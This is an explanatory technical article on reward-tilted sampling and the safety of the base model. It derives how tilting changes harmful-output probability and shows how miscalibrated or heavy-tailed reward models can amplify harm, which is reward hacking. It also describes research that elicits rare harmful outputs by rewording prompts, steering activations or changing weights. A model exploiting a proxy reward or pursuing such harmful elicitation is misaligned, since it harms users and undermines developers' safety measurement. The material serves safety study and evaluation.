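# Reward-tilted sampling and the safety of the base language model

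## What does reward tilting do to a language model?

Reward-tilted sampling steers a language model as it produces an answer, without changing its weights. The model supplies possible answers and a reward function scores them, so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers use methods of this kind to raise accuracy in mathematics and programming and to make harmful answers rarer. How safe the result is depends heavily on the starting model, since the method can only change the probability of answers that this model could already give.

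### Language models and their training

A language model takes a prompt, x, and produces an answer, y, one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a random draw picks one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it, as Faria and Smith (2025) set out in *Sample, Don't Search*. If an answer consists of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is 0.09. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt sum to one. For the purposes of tilting, a model is a very long list of answers and their probabilities, most of which are tiny.

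Training determines those numbers. A pretrained model has learned only to predict text, most of it from the web. It may respond to a question with an answer or with five more questions, because web pages contain both patterns. A supervised model is a pretrained model that has been trained further on example answers to instructions, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). An aligned model has then been trained on human preferences or safety data, usually to make it helpful and to make it refuse harmful requests. "Aligned" here refers only to this training, and an aligned model may still behave badly. The openly released Tülu 3 family, which Faria and Smith used in their experiments, includes both supervised and aligned models. Tülu 3 8B SFT is a supervised model, and Tülu 3 8B DPO is the aligned model made by training it further on preference data.

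### The tilted distribution

Call the starting model the base model, whatever training it has had, and write its distribution as π0. Many papers call it the reference model. The tilted distribution is

π(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π0(y|x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x under the base model, and r(x,y) is the reward, a single number. The reward usually comes from a second network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer, so it is a proxy for quality and can be wrong. The exponential turns the reward into a positive multiplier, and a smaller β makes the tilt stronger. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of π0(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) over all answers to the prompt, makes the new probabilities sum to one.

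Only differences in reward matter, because adding the same constant to every reward changes Z by the same factor and cancels out. For two answers a and b,

π(a|x)/π(b|x) = π0(a|x)/π0(b|x) · exp((r(x,a) − r(x,b))/β)

so at β = 1 a one-point advantage multiplies the ratio by about 2.7, and at β = 0.5 by about 7.4. As β grows without limit, the tilt vanishes and the base model comes back. As β shrinks towards zero, nearly all the probability moves to the highest-reward answer, though only, as Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) note in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, among answers in the base model's support, meaning those to which it gives some probability.

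The work to credit for this view of language models is Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, although Wang and colleagues trace the same formula to papers in information theory from 1966 and 1975. Korbak and his co-authors were analysing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of making an aligned model. RLHF adjusts a model's weights to raise its average reward, with a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. For a candidate distribution π, the quantity to maximise is

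J(π) = E_π[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π‖π0)

where E_π[r(x,y)] is the average reward of answers drawn from π, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the drift:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x))

The KL divergence of π from π0 is the average, over answers drawn from π, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under π and its probability under π0. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats.

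The tilted distribution is exactly the one that maximises J, and the proof takes three lines. Fix a prompt, leave x out of the notation, and write π* for the tilted distribution:

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) · [r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π0(y))]

= −β · Σ_y π(y) · log(π(y) / (π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β)))

= β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The last step replaces π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β) with Z·π*(y), which is equal to it by the definition of π*. Since Z does not depend on π, J is largest when KL(π‖π*) is smallest, and KL(π‖π*) reaches its minimum of zero when π is π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) uses the same argument for software agents that act over many steps. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that the optimum is still unique and has the same form when the divergence from π0 is capped instead of penalised.

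Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the tilted distribution as the posterior. For example, if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that an answer is inoffensive and β = 1, the tilted distribution is the base model's distribution conditional on the answer being inoffensive. They conclude that choosing the target distribution and reaching it are separate problems. RLHF approaches the target by changing the model's weights, but a sampler can approach the same target without changing them.

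Korbak and colleagues argue that the base model should still influence the result even if the reward measures what people want, because pure reward maximisation collapses the distribution onto one or a few top-scoring answers. The blog version of their paper, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, reproduces an example in which the reward was 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. Repeating the word did not increase the reward, yet the model ended up mentioning Paris as often as it could. One commenter on the post called closeness to the original distribution "more of a hack" and argued for putting everything one cares about, including diversity, into the reward. Another replied that people may never be able to give reliable feedback on hard questions, and that staying close to existing data then guards against exploiting errors in that feedback.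 That reply is a good reason to keep the KL term, but it assumes that the base distribution is a decent one to stay close to.

Papers on tilting start from different base models. Korbak and colleagues assume a pretrained model. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) take the base to be a model after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Hwang and colleagues designed their method for closed commercial models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3, whose developers had already trained them to refuse harmful requests. The mathematics is the same in each case, but a safety result for one starting point need not carry over to another.

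### A worked example

Suppose a user asks what to do about a neighbour's dog that barks all night, and the model can give only four answers. The probabilities and rewards below are invented.

| Answer | Base probability | Reward | Tilted, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk to the neighbour, then complain to the council | 0.30 | 2 | 0.562 | 0.783 |
| Buy earplugs | 0.60 | 1 | 0.413 | 0.212 |
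| Leave poisoned meat by the fence | 0.10 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| Call a free local mediator, with the correct number | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 1, the multipliers for the first three answers are e² ≈ 7.39, e ≈ 2.72 and 1. Multiplying them by the base probabilities gives 2.217, 1.631 and 0.100, which sum to Z ≈ 3.948. Dividing by Z gives the fourth column. Halving β to 0.5 squares each multiplier. The average reward rises from 1.2 under the base model to 1.54 at β = 1 and 1.78 at β = 0.5, while the KL divergence from the base model rises from zero to 0.16 and 0.52 nats.

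The example also illustrates that the tilted distribution maximises J. At β = 1 it scores J = 1.54 − 0.16, or about 1.37, while the unchanged base model scores 1.2. Always recommending the talk with the neighbour has an average reward of 2, but its KL divergence is log(1/0.30) ≈ 1.20 nats, so it scores 0.80.

Tilting reduced the poisoned-meat answer from one in ten answers to about one in two hundred, but did not eliminate it. The mediator, the best of the four answers, never appears at any β because the base model cannot produce it.

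### Drawing answers from the tilted distribution

Nobody can fill in such a table for a real model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 possible answers of 100 tokens, and Z is a sum over all of them. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) states the practical problem as drawing an answer from the tilted distribution, given the ability to sample answers from the base model and look up the multiplier for any particular answer.

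The simplest widely used method is best-of-N, which draws N answers independently from the base model, scores them, and returns the one with the highest reward. A larger N acts much like a smaller β, but the effect of increasing N diminishes quickly. Assuming that rewards follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, Faria and Smith derive that the β matching a given N falls approximately as 1/√(2 log N). Going from 100 draws to 10,000 therefore strengthens the tilt by a factor of only about 1.4.

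Best-of-N differs from the tilt because it uses only the order of the rewards and ignores their size. In the example above, best-of-4 recommends the talk with the neighbour 76% of the time and earplugs 24%, close to the tilt at β = 0.5. But it returns the poisoned meat only when all four draws are the poisoned meat, which happens once in 10,000 times, compared with about once in 200 under the tilt. Yang and colleagues prove that the two methods become equivalent for long answers, but they assume that the model's tokens are independent of one another and that the reward adds up over tokens. Best-of-N has done better in experiments than those assumptions would suggest. On one safety dataset and one summarisation dataset, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that it came close to the highest reward that theory allows for a given KL divergence, while PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning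 algorithms, fell well short. A variant called soft best-of-N picks among the N draws at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β), and converges to the tilted distribution as N grows.

Markov chain methods revise one answer many times over instead of drawing many answers at once. In QAlign, the sampler of Faria and Smith, each round goes as follows:

1. Pick a random position in the current answer and cut off everything after it.
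2. Have the base model write a new ending.
3. Score the new answer. If its reward is higher, accept it; if its reward is lower by some amount d, accept it with probability exp(−d/β), and otherwise keep the old answer. (A small correction applies when the lengths differ.)

The rule doesn't require the unknown Z, because it compares two answers and Z cancels from their ratio. At β = 0.5, the chain accepts about 14% of revisions that lower the reward by one point. After enough rounds, the answers the chain visits follow the tilted distribution. With Tülu 3 8B SFT as the base model, QAlign followed by a vote among the visited answers made fewer errors than Tülu 3 8B DPO, on average over five benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge, truthfulness and instruction-following. So reweighting a supervised model can compete with training it further, but it requires more computation for every prompt.

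Sequential Monte Carlo works on many unfinished answers in parallel. It extends each by a few tokens from the base model and weights it by how promising it looks. It then resamples, drawing a new set from the old one in proportion to the weights, which drops weak beginnings and duplicates strong ones. The cycle repeats until the answers are complete. In *Sampling for Quality*, Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026) resample only when a few answers carry most of the weight, which limits the loss of variety.

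The hard part is judging an answer that has barely begun. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train auxiliary functions to predict an answer's final score while it is still unfinished. Hwang and colleagues train a similar predictor on trial runs of the agent. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues avoid the extra training by sampling a few continuations and scoring those. Even with a perfect predictor, the method matches the tilted distribution exactly only in the limit of infinitely many parallel answers.

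### Zero stays zero, and positive stays positive

For any finite reward, exp(r/β) is positive, so an answer has zero probability after the tilt exactly when it has zero probability under the base model, however high or low its reward. The objective J also rules out answers the base model can't produce, because a distribution that gave any probability to an answer with π0 = 0 would have an infinite KL divergence from the base model. The samplers can't return such answers either, since every token they return comes from the base model.

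Probabilities of exactly zero hardly ever occur in practice. A language model converts its internal scores into token probabilities with an exponential function, the softmax, which never yields exactly zero, so every string of tokens has some probability, including every harmful one. Exact zeros arise when someone imposes them, for example with a decoding setting that discards unlikely tokens or a rule that bans certain outputs. Without such a measure, a tilt can make a harmful answer rare but not impossible, and how rare depends on its base probability and on the gap in reward.

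Reward tilting can favour bad behaviour as well as good, depending on the reward. Zhao and colleagues set a target that favoured undesirable outputs and used their method to sample such outputs efficiently from a pretrained model, as material for safety training and for automated searches for a model's failures.

The tilted model also keeps any faults of the base model that the reward doesn't penalize. By the ratio formula above, two answers with equal rewards keep the ratio they had before the tilt. If a base model states a dangerous dose of a medicine half as often as the correct one, and the reward model scores both answers the same, the tilted model will also state the dangerous dose half as often as the correct one, at every value of β.

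## How much harmful probability is left after tilting?

A harmful request usually has a huge number of harmful answers, which differ in wording and reward. Safety depends on their total probability. For a given prompt, let H be the set of harmful answers and S the set of safe ones. The harmful mass, p, is the probability that an answer from the base model is in H.

### The amplification factor

Adding up the tilted probabilities of all the harmful answers gives

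π(H) = p · M_H / Z

where M_H is the average of exp(r/β) over the harmful answers, weighted by how often the base model gives each of them. Adding up the safe answers gives π(S) = (1 − p) · M_S / Z in the same way, and dividing one by the other removes Z:

π(H)/π(S) = p/(1 − p) · M_H/M_S

Tilting therefore multiplies the odds of harm by M_H/M_S, the amplification factor, so it makes harm less likely only when this factor is below one. In the barking dog example at β = 1, p is 0.1, M_H is 1 and M_S is (0.3 · 7.39 + 0.6 · 2.72)/0.9 ≈ 4.28. The odds of recommending poisoned meat fall from 1/9 to about 0.026, which corresponds to the 2.5% probability in the table.

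Suppose a base model gives a harmful answer once in a thousand times, and a reward model scores every harmful answer 10β lower than every safe one. The amplification factor is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.000045, so about 4.5 answers in 100 million are harmful after the tilt, a reduction by a factor of about 22,000. A service that handled a billion such prompts a day would still give about 45 harmful answers.

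Real reward models are less consistent than this, which matters because M_H is an average of exponentials, so the highest-scoring harmful answers contribute most of it. Suppose that the reward model scores one harmful answer in a thousand like a safe one, while the other 999 still get 10β less. The amplification factor is then 0.999 · e⁻¹⁰ + 0.001 ≈ 0.00105, which is 23 times larger than before, and about one answer in a million is harmful. About 96% of the remaining harmful answers are ones that the reward model misscored. Halving β barely helps, because the factor can't fall below 0.001 however strong the tilt.

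### How far a tilt can lower the harm

Even a reward model that overlooks nothing can't remove harm completely if its scores have a limited range. Suppose that every reward lies between a and a + R. Each harmful answer gets a multiplier of at least exp(a/β), while Z, the average multiplier over all base answers, is at most exp((a + R)/β). The ratio of the two gives a floor:

π(H) ≥ p · exp(−R/β)

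The floor depends strongly on β. Monteiro Paes and colleagues varied β between 0.01 and 10 when they computed the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence. For a reward model whose scores span 10 points, the floor is 37% of p at β = 10 and 0.0045% of p at β = 1. At β = 0.01 it is p · e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. Strong tilting could therefore make harmful answers negligibly rare in principle, but only those that the reward model reliably scores lower than safe ones.

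### How far a tilt can raise it

Swapping the top and bottom of the reward range in the same argument gives a ceiling of p · exp(R/β) on the harmful probability, which matters when the reward favours harmful answers. Developers often control a model's drift from the base model more directly, by adjusting β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target (*Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024). However, a model that stays within K nats of a safe base model may still be unsafe.

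To see how much safety such a budget provides, let q be the harmful mass of a new distribution π with KL(π‖π0) ≤ K. Merging all the harmful answers into one outcome and all the safe answers into another can't increase the KL divergence, so

K ≥ q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

≥ q · log(1/p) − log 2

The second line drops the term (1 − q) · log(1/(1 − p)), which is never negative, and uses the fact that q · log q + (1 − q) · log(1 − q) is never below −log 2. Rearranging gives

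q ≤ (K + log 2) / log(1/p)

For K = 10 and p = one in a million, the limit on harmful probability is 10.69/13.82, or 77%. The bound is nearly tight here, since solving the first inequality exactly gives 76%, and a distribution with that much harm exists. It multiplies the probability of every harmful answer by about 760,000 and scales down the safe ones so that the probabilities still sum to 1. Making the base model safer lowers the limit only slowly, because the limit depends on the logarithm of p. At p = one in a billion, the same budget still allows 52%.

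A budget of ten nats also allows only a small average change per token in a long answer. The KL divergence of a whole answer is the expected sum of the divergences at its tokens, so an answer of a thousand tokens reaches ten nats at 0.01 nats per token. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) makes a related point about agents trained to imitate people. A policy with near-optimal reward can have a small KL divergence from the imitator, however safely those people behave. Whether tilting makes a model more harmful depends on the reward, and we can infer little about rare harms from the KL budget alone.

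The chi-squared divergence is a stricter measure of drift than the KL divergence. It is the average of (π/π0 − 1)² over base answers, so it rises steeply when a rare answer becomes much more likely. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that training a model to imitate only its own successful outputs amounts to maximising a first-order estimate of improvement under a cap on this divergence. Merging outcomes as before shows that a cap of C limits the harmful mass to p + √(C · p(1 − p)). For C = 10 and p = one in a million, that is 0.3%. This cap also keeps the KL divergence to at most log 11, or 2.4 nats, but a KL cap of 2.4 nats alone would allow a harmful mass of 21%.

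Best-of-N has a limit of its own, because it can return a harmful answer only if at least one of its N draws is harmful:

π_N(H) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^N

Best-of-N reaches this limit when the reward ranks every harmful answer above every safe one. The general case follows from an exact formula for rewards without ties, derived by Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. The probability that best-of-N returns answer y is F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N, where F(y) is the probability that a base draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. If every harmful answer ranks below every safe one, the harmful probability shrinks to p^N.

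The formula also implies that best-of-N can't multiply any answer's probability by more than N, so it is much safer than its KL divergence suggests. Beirami and colleagues prove that this divergence is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which earlier papers had treated as its exact value. For 60,000 draws, this bound is about 10 nats. If p is one in a million, best-of-60,000 returns a harmful answer at most 5.8% of the time, even if the reward always ranks harmful answers highest. Another distribution with a KL divergence of 10 nats could return one 76% of the time.

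### Is "reachable" an empty word?

One could object that it is uninformative to say a tilt leaves harmful outputs reachable, because further training would not make them unreachable either. A softmax never yields an exact zero, so every harmful answer is reachable from a pretrained model, from the same model after any amount of safety training, and from a network with random weights.

The objection is correct about which answers have nonzero probability. RLHF with a KL penalty aims at the same tilted distribution as a sampler, so it is no better at reducing probabilities to zero. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, likewise write that safety tuning can suppress unsafe behaviour without eliminating it. But the objection leaves out how large the nonzero probabilities are. A random network with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives any particular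 100-token answer a probability of around 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, which is too small for any number of users to ever see it. A total probability of harmful answers of one in a million does matter, because popular services handle billions of queries a day.

If each of n independent queries has probability p of producing a harmful answer, the expected number of harmful answers is np, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a million queries and p = one in a million, the expected number is 1 and the chance of at least one is about 63%. (A footnote in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) treats these two quantities as equal, which is accurate only when np is well below one.) Whether harm is reachable in practice therefore depends on the number of queries. It is reachable when p is not much smaller than 1/n.

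An estimate of p also needs to specify the prompt, since p can change enormously with the wording of a question. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 harmful questions in 25 ways each, without adversarial tricks. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated the harmful mass of Microsoft's Phi-4 model at about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst rewrite. The rewording multiplied the odds of harm by about 250,000, roughly eleven times the 22,000-fold reduction in the earlier example. Picking the worst of 25 estimates exaggerates the effect somewhat, and an estimate near one in a million is rough. Still, plain sampling from the worst-rated rewrites did produce harmful answers after fewer draws.

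### Truncation and finite sampling

Some decoding settings do give some answers a probability of exactly zero. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold, such as 0.95. (This p is not the harmful mass.) Both methods discard the other tokens and rescale the probabilities of those they keep. If any token of an answer falls outside the set at its step, the answer has probability zero, before and after any tilt.

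Truncation removes unlikely tokens, whether or not they lead to harm. Suppose the first token of a refusal has probability 0.90, the first token of a harmful answer has 0.06, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.04. At a threshold of 0.95, top-p sampling keeps the first two and discards the rest, so the probability of the harmful token rises from 0.06 to 0.0625. If the refusal token had 0.96 and the harmful token 0.03, the same setting would remove the harmful token. But a different prompt can easily shift the probabilities enough that the harmful token is kept.

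Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, is top-k sampling with k = 1. Each prompt then has a single answer, so its harmful mass is either 0 or 1. Angell and colleagues measured how much probability of harm greedy decoding hides. They asked five openly released, safety-trained models 313 harmful questions from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreaks. For each question they took the greedy answer and then drew 10,000 answers at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

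| Model | Questions with a harmful greedy answer | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B would look about equally safe in a test with one greedy answer per question, but repeated sampling shows a clear difference. The right-hand column needs some caution because a trained classifier decided which answers were harmful, and even a tiny error rate adds up over 10,000 draws. If the classifier wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of questions would have at least one answer marked harmful even if the model were perfectly safe. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests the error rate was well below that, at least on that model's answers, but false alarms could account for part of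 the higher figures.

Greedy decoding doesn't eliminate rare failures either, because a rare prompt may still lead to a harmful answer. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimate how often a random prompt makes greedy decoding produce a particular token in transformers with one, two or four layers. The tokens they study appear between once in 100,000 prompts and once in a billion.

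Finite sampling provides weaker protection. A sampler returns only what it has drawn, so best-of-100 with p = one in a million returns a harmful answer at most once in 10,000 times, even if the exact tilted distribution would give harm most of the probability. More elaborate samplers can miss rare answers too. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses an exponential tilt to bring out a model's rare outputs, with a Markov chain that cuts and rewrites answers much as QAlign does. The study found unusually hard-to-read stories from TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories. When Yang, Mittal and colleagues tried this method on events with known probabilities below about 10⁻⁵, the chain never found one.

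A developer can't rely on such misses for safety, because more computation makes them less likely and the draws add up over queries. A service that draws 100 candidates for each of a billion prompts makes 100 billion draws. At p = one in a million, about 100,000 of them are harmful, and only the reward determines how many reach a user.

### Estimating harms too rare to see in testing

If a developer draws 10,000 answers to a prompt and none is harmful, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3 in 10,000. Showing in the same way that p is below one in a billion would take about three billion harmless draws for every prompt. Researchers have found two ways to avoid drawing so many answers. One extrapolates from small tests, and the other deliberately makes harmful answers more common.

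Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate across queries. They define the elicitation probability of a query as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour, which for harmful behaviour is the harmful mass p. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to p_n, the chance of at least one bad answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n)

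This can be high even when no single query is dangerous, but in practice much of the risk often comes from the worst few queries. Jones and colleagues found that the logarithm of the largest elicitation probability moves towards zero as a power of the number of queries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and under this rule it would shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The probability would then be about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would almost certainly have produced no harmful answers.

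To test the rule, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking how to make it. They fitted the rule to the ten highest elicitation probabilities among 100 to 1,000 queries and used it to forecast the highest among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler forecast based on a log-normal distribution. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must often have been far off.

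Most of these experiments tracked the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and checked them for a telling keyword, with an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test set, far fewer than a real service handles. The later queries also came from the same source as the test queries, whereas real users change what they ask, and some will adapt their questions to whatever has worked before.

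The other approach, importance sampling, draws answers from an unsafe version of the model and corrects for the change. Angell and colleagues make the unsafe version by shifting the model's internal activations in the direction associated with harmful answers. They weight each harmful answer y by π0(y)/u(y), where u(y) is its probability under the unsafe version, and count safe answers as zero. The average over all draws is an unbiased estimate of p. With 500 samples, they could estimate harmful probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. Plain sampling needs 10 to 20 times as many samples.

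Yang, Mittal and colleagues reach much rarer events by changing the model's weights instead of its activations. On GPT-2 Small, an old model with about 120 million parameters, 128 samples per estimate were enough for events rarer than one in ten million. In 95% of repeated runs, the estimate was within 1.2 orders of magnitude of the truth on average, or a factor of about 16. To check their estimates, they chose events whose probabilities they could establish independently, such as the presence of particular tokens. Their largest model had 2.6 billion parameters. They have therefore shown that their method can measure one-in-a-billion events in small models, but have not yet shown that it works for equally rare harms in a large model.

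Importance sampling could also estimate π(H), the harmful probability that remains after a reward tilt. The estimate is found by multiplying each harmful answer's weight by exp(r/β), averaging over all draws and dividing by Z, which can itself be estimated from ordinary base samples when the tilt is not too strong. The result will usually be too low if the unsafe version rarely produces the overlooked harmful answers, which have high rewards and account for most of M_H.

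## What happens when harmful outputs earn high reward?

A reward tilt makes harm more likely whenever the amplification factor is above one. This requires a reward model that gives high scores to at least some harmful answers, and the usual training method can easily produce such a model.

### How reward models come to favour harm

Most preference data consist of comparisons between answers to ordinary requests. The preferred answer usually does what the user asked, goes into detail, sounds confident and perhaps flatters the user a little. A reward model trained on these comparisons learns to score those features highly. Working instructions for making a poison have most of them, while a refusal is short and doesn't do what the user asked. If the training data contain few harmful answers, the reward model has little evidence that harmful requests are an exception.

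A less obvious fault comes from the choice of answers to compare. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b is 1/(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))). As Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out, the training loss then depends only on reward differences within the compared pairs. Suppose raters compared compliant answers only with other compliant answers, and refusals only with other refusals. This can happen when a developer generates one batch of answers to be helpful and another to be harmless. Adding 10 points to the reward of every compliant answer would then leave the loss unchanged. The data would determine which instructions for the poison are clearest and which refusal is most polite, but not whether the instructions should score below the refusal. In practice, the gap between them will depend on what the network has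 learned from other prompts, and it may turn out correct. A few direct comparisons between instructions and refusals would make that much more likely.

### A bonus for harm

Suppose that all safe answers to a prompt have the same reward and all harmful ones score b points more. Tilting then multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by an amplification factor of exp(b/β). If the base model gives a harmful answer with probability p = 0.001 and b = 5β, the odds rise from 1/999 to 148/999, so the tilted model gives a harmful answer about 13% of the time. Its KL divergence from the base model is only 0.5 nats.

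The share of harmful answers depends strongly on β. When the base model gives harmful answers with probability p = one in a thousand, a bonus of b = 5 points raises their share to 1.2% at β = 2, 13% at β = 1 and 96% at β = 0.5. Harmful answers become the majority once b exceeds β · log((1 − p)/p), which is 6.9β for p = one in a thousand and 13.8β for p = one in a million. A safer base model raises this threshold, but only by 2.3β for each tenfold reduction in p.

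Whether a bonus of 5β is realistic also depends on β. At β = 1, the bonus is 5 points, which on the Bradley–Terry scale means the reward model predicts that people will prefer the harmful answer 99.3% of the time. A developer would probably notice an error that large. But at β = 0.1 the bonus is only half a point, and the predicted preference falls to 62%. At β = 0.05 it is 56%. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues tuned PPO and GRPO on their safety dataset, they tried values of β between 0.001 and 0.05. Those algorithms fell well short of the exact tilt, which probably reduced the effect of such small values. With a sampler that came closer to the tilt, a slight bias toward compliance in the reward model would be enough to make harmful answers common.

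### Equal average rewards are not enough

A developer might test a reward model by checking that harmful answers don't score higher than safe ones on average. This test can miss the danger, because the highest scores contribute most to the amplification factor. If rewards follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of exp(r/β) is exp(μ/β + σ²/(2β²)). The amplification factor is therefore

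M_H/M_S = exp((μ_H − μ_S)/β + (σ_H² − σ_S²)/(2β²))

where the subscripts stand for harmful and safe answers. If the means are equal, only the widths matter. With σ_H = 2 and σ_S = 1, the factor is 4.5 at β = 1 and 403 at β = 0.5. For p = 0.001, the harmful mass rises to 0.45% and 29%.

Harmful answers produce a disproportionate share of the extreme scores because their scores vary more. When both groups have a mean score of zero, a harmful answer has a 2.3% chance of scoring above 4, while a safe answer has a chance of about 0.003%. Only one answer in a thousand is harmful, but harmful answers make up 42% of those that score above 4.

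Faria and Smith derive the general rule for a mixture of two Gaussians in order to relate best-of-N to the tilt. The tilt preserves both standard deviations, raises each mean by σ²/β and multiplies each component's weight by exp(μ/β + σ²/(2β²)). As β shrinks, the σ² term outgrows the μ term, so the wider component ends up with most of the weight even if its mean is lower. Faria and Smith checked the mixture assumption on mathematics questions, where the scores of 1,024 answers per question formed two clusters. Those clusters did not correspond to harmful and safe answers, but the algebra holds for any two groups with Gaussian rewards.

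The table gives the harmful mass for p = 0.001 when safe answers have mean reward 0 and standard deviation 1.

| β | Harmful answers: mean 0, s.d. 2 | Harmful answers: mean −3, s.d. 2 | Harmful answers: mean −3, s.d. 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15% | 0.032% | 0.022% |
| 1 | 0.45% | 0.022% | 0.0050% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 0.10% | 0.00025% |
| 0.25 | over 99.99% | 99.4% | 0.0000006% |

If the rewards of harmful outputs have a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 2, lowering β reduces harm until β = 1 and then increases it. At β = 0.5, the benefit of tilting is gone. A developer who tested only β = 2 and β = 1 would see harm fall and might conclude that a stronger tilt would be safer still.

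Comparing the average rewards of harmful and safe answers under the tilted distribution is a better test than comparing them under the base model. The logarithm of the amplification factor changes with 1/β at a rate equal to the average reward of harmful answers minus that of safe ones, both taken under the tilted distribution. Strengthening the tilt slightly therefore raises the harmful mass exactly when harmful answers have a higher average reward than safe ones under the current tilt. In the example, both averages are 1 at β = 1, where the harmful mass is lowest.

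The last row of the table should not be taken literally. At β = 0.25 the tilt raises the mean of the wider group by 16 points, or eight standard deviations, and a sample of 1,024 answers provides no information about rewards that extreme. Real rewards also have a maximum, so in the limit as β approaches zero, whether the tilted model produces harmful output depends on whether the single highest-scoring answer is harmful.

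### Heavy-tailed reward errors

With Gaussian rewards, very high scores are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* examines reward errors that make such scores less rare. It writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while Gaussian and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

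If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. Such a policy raises the total probability of answers scoring above a high threshold t to c/t, for a chosen constant c, and scales the other answers' probabilities down evenly. Because the high-scoring answers are each worth more than t, this adds about c points or more to the average. As t grows, the KL divergence goes to zero.

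Suppose that the base model exceeds a score of t with probability t⁻³, and take c = 10. With a threshold of 1,000, the favoured answers get 1% of the probability, and the KL divergence is 0.15 nats. With a threshold of 1,000,000, they get 0.001%, and the divergence is 0.0003 nats. If the probability of exceeding t were e^(−t) instead, the same ten points would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold.

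If V is light-tailed, the true reward barely changes under such a policy, because the policy is almost identical to the base model. So the proxy reward can rise enormously without any gain in true reward. On average these policies are also hardly worse than the base model, so the theorem is less alarming for safety than its name suggests. However, V may not be light-tailed if a few outputs could do catastrophic damage. The true reward would then have a heavy lower tail, and the same construction could produce a policy with a tiny KL divergence from the base model but a huge expected loss.

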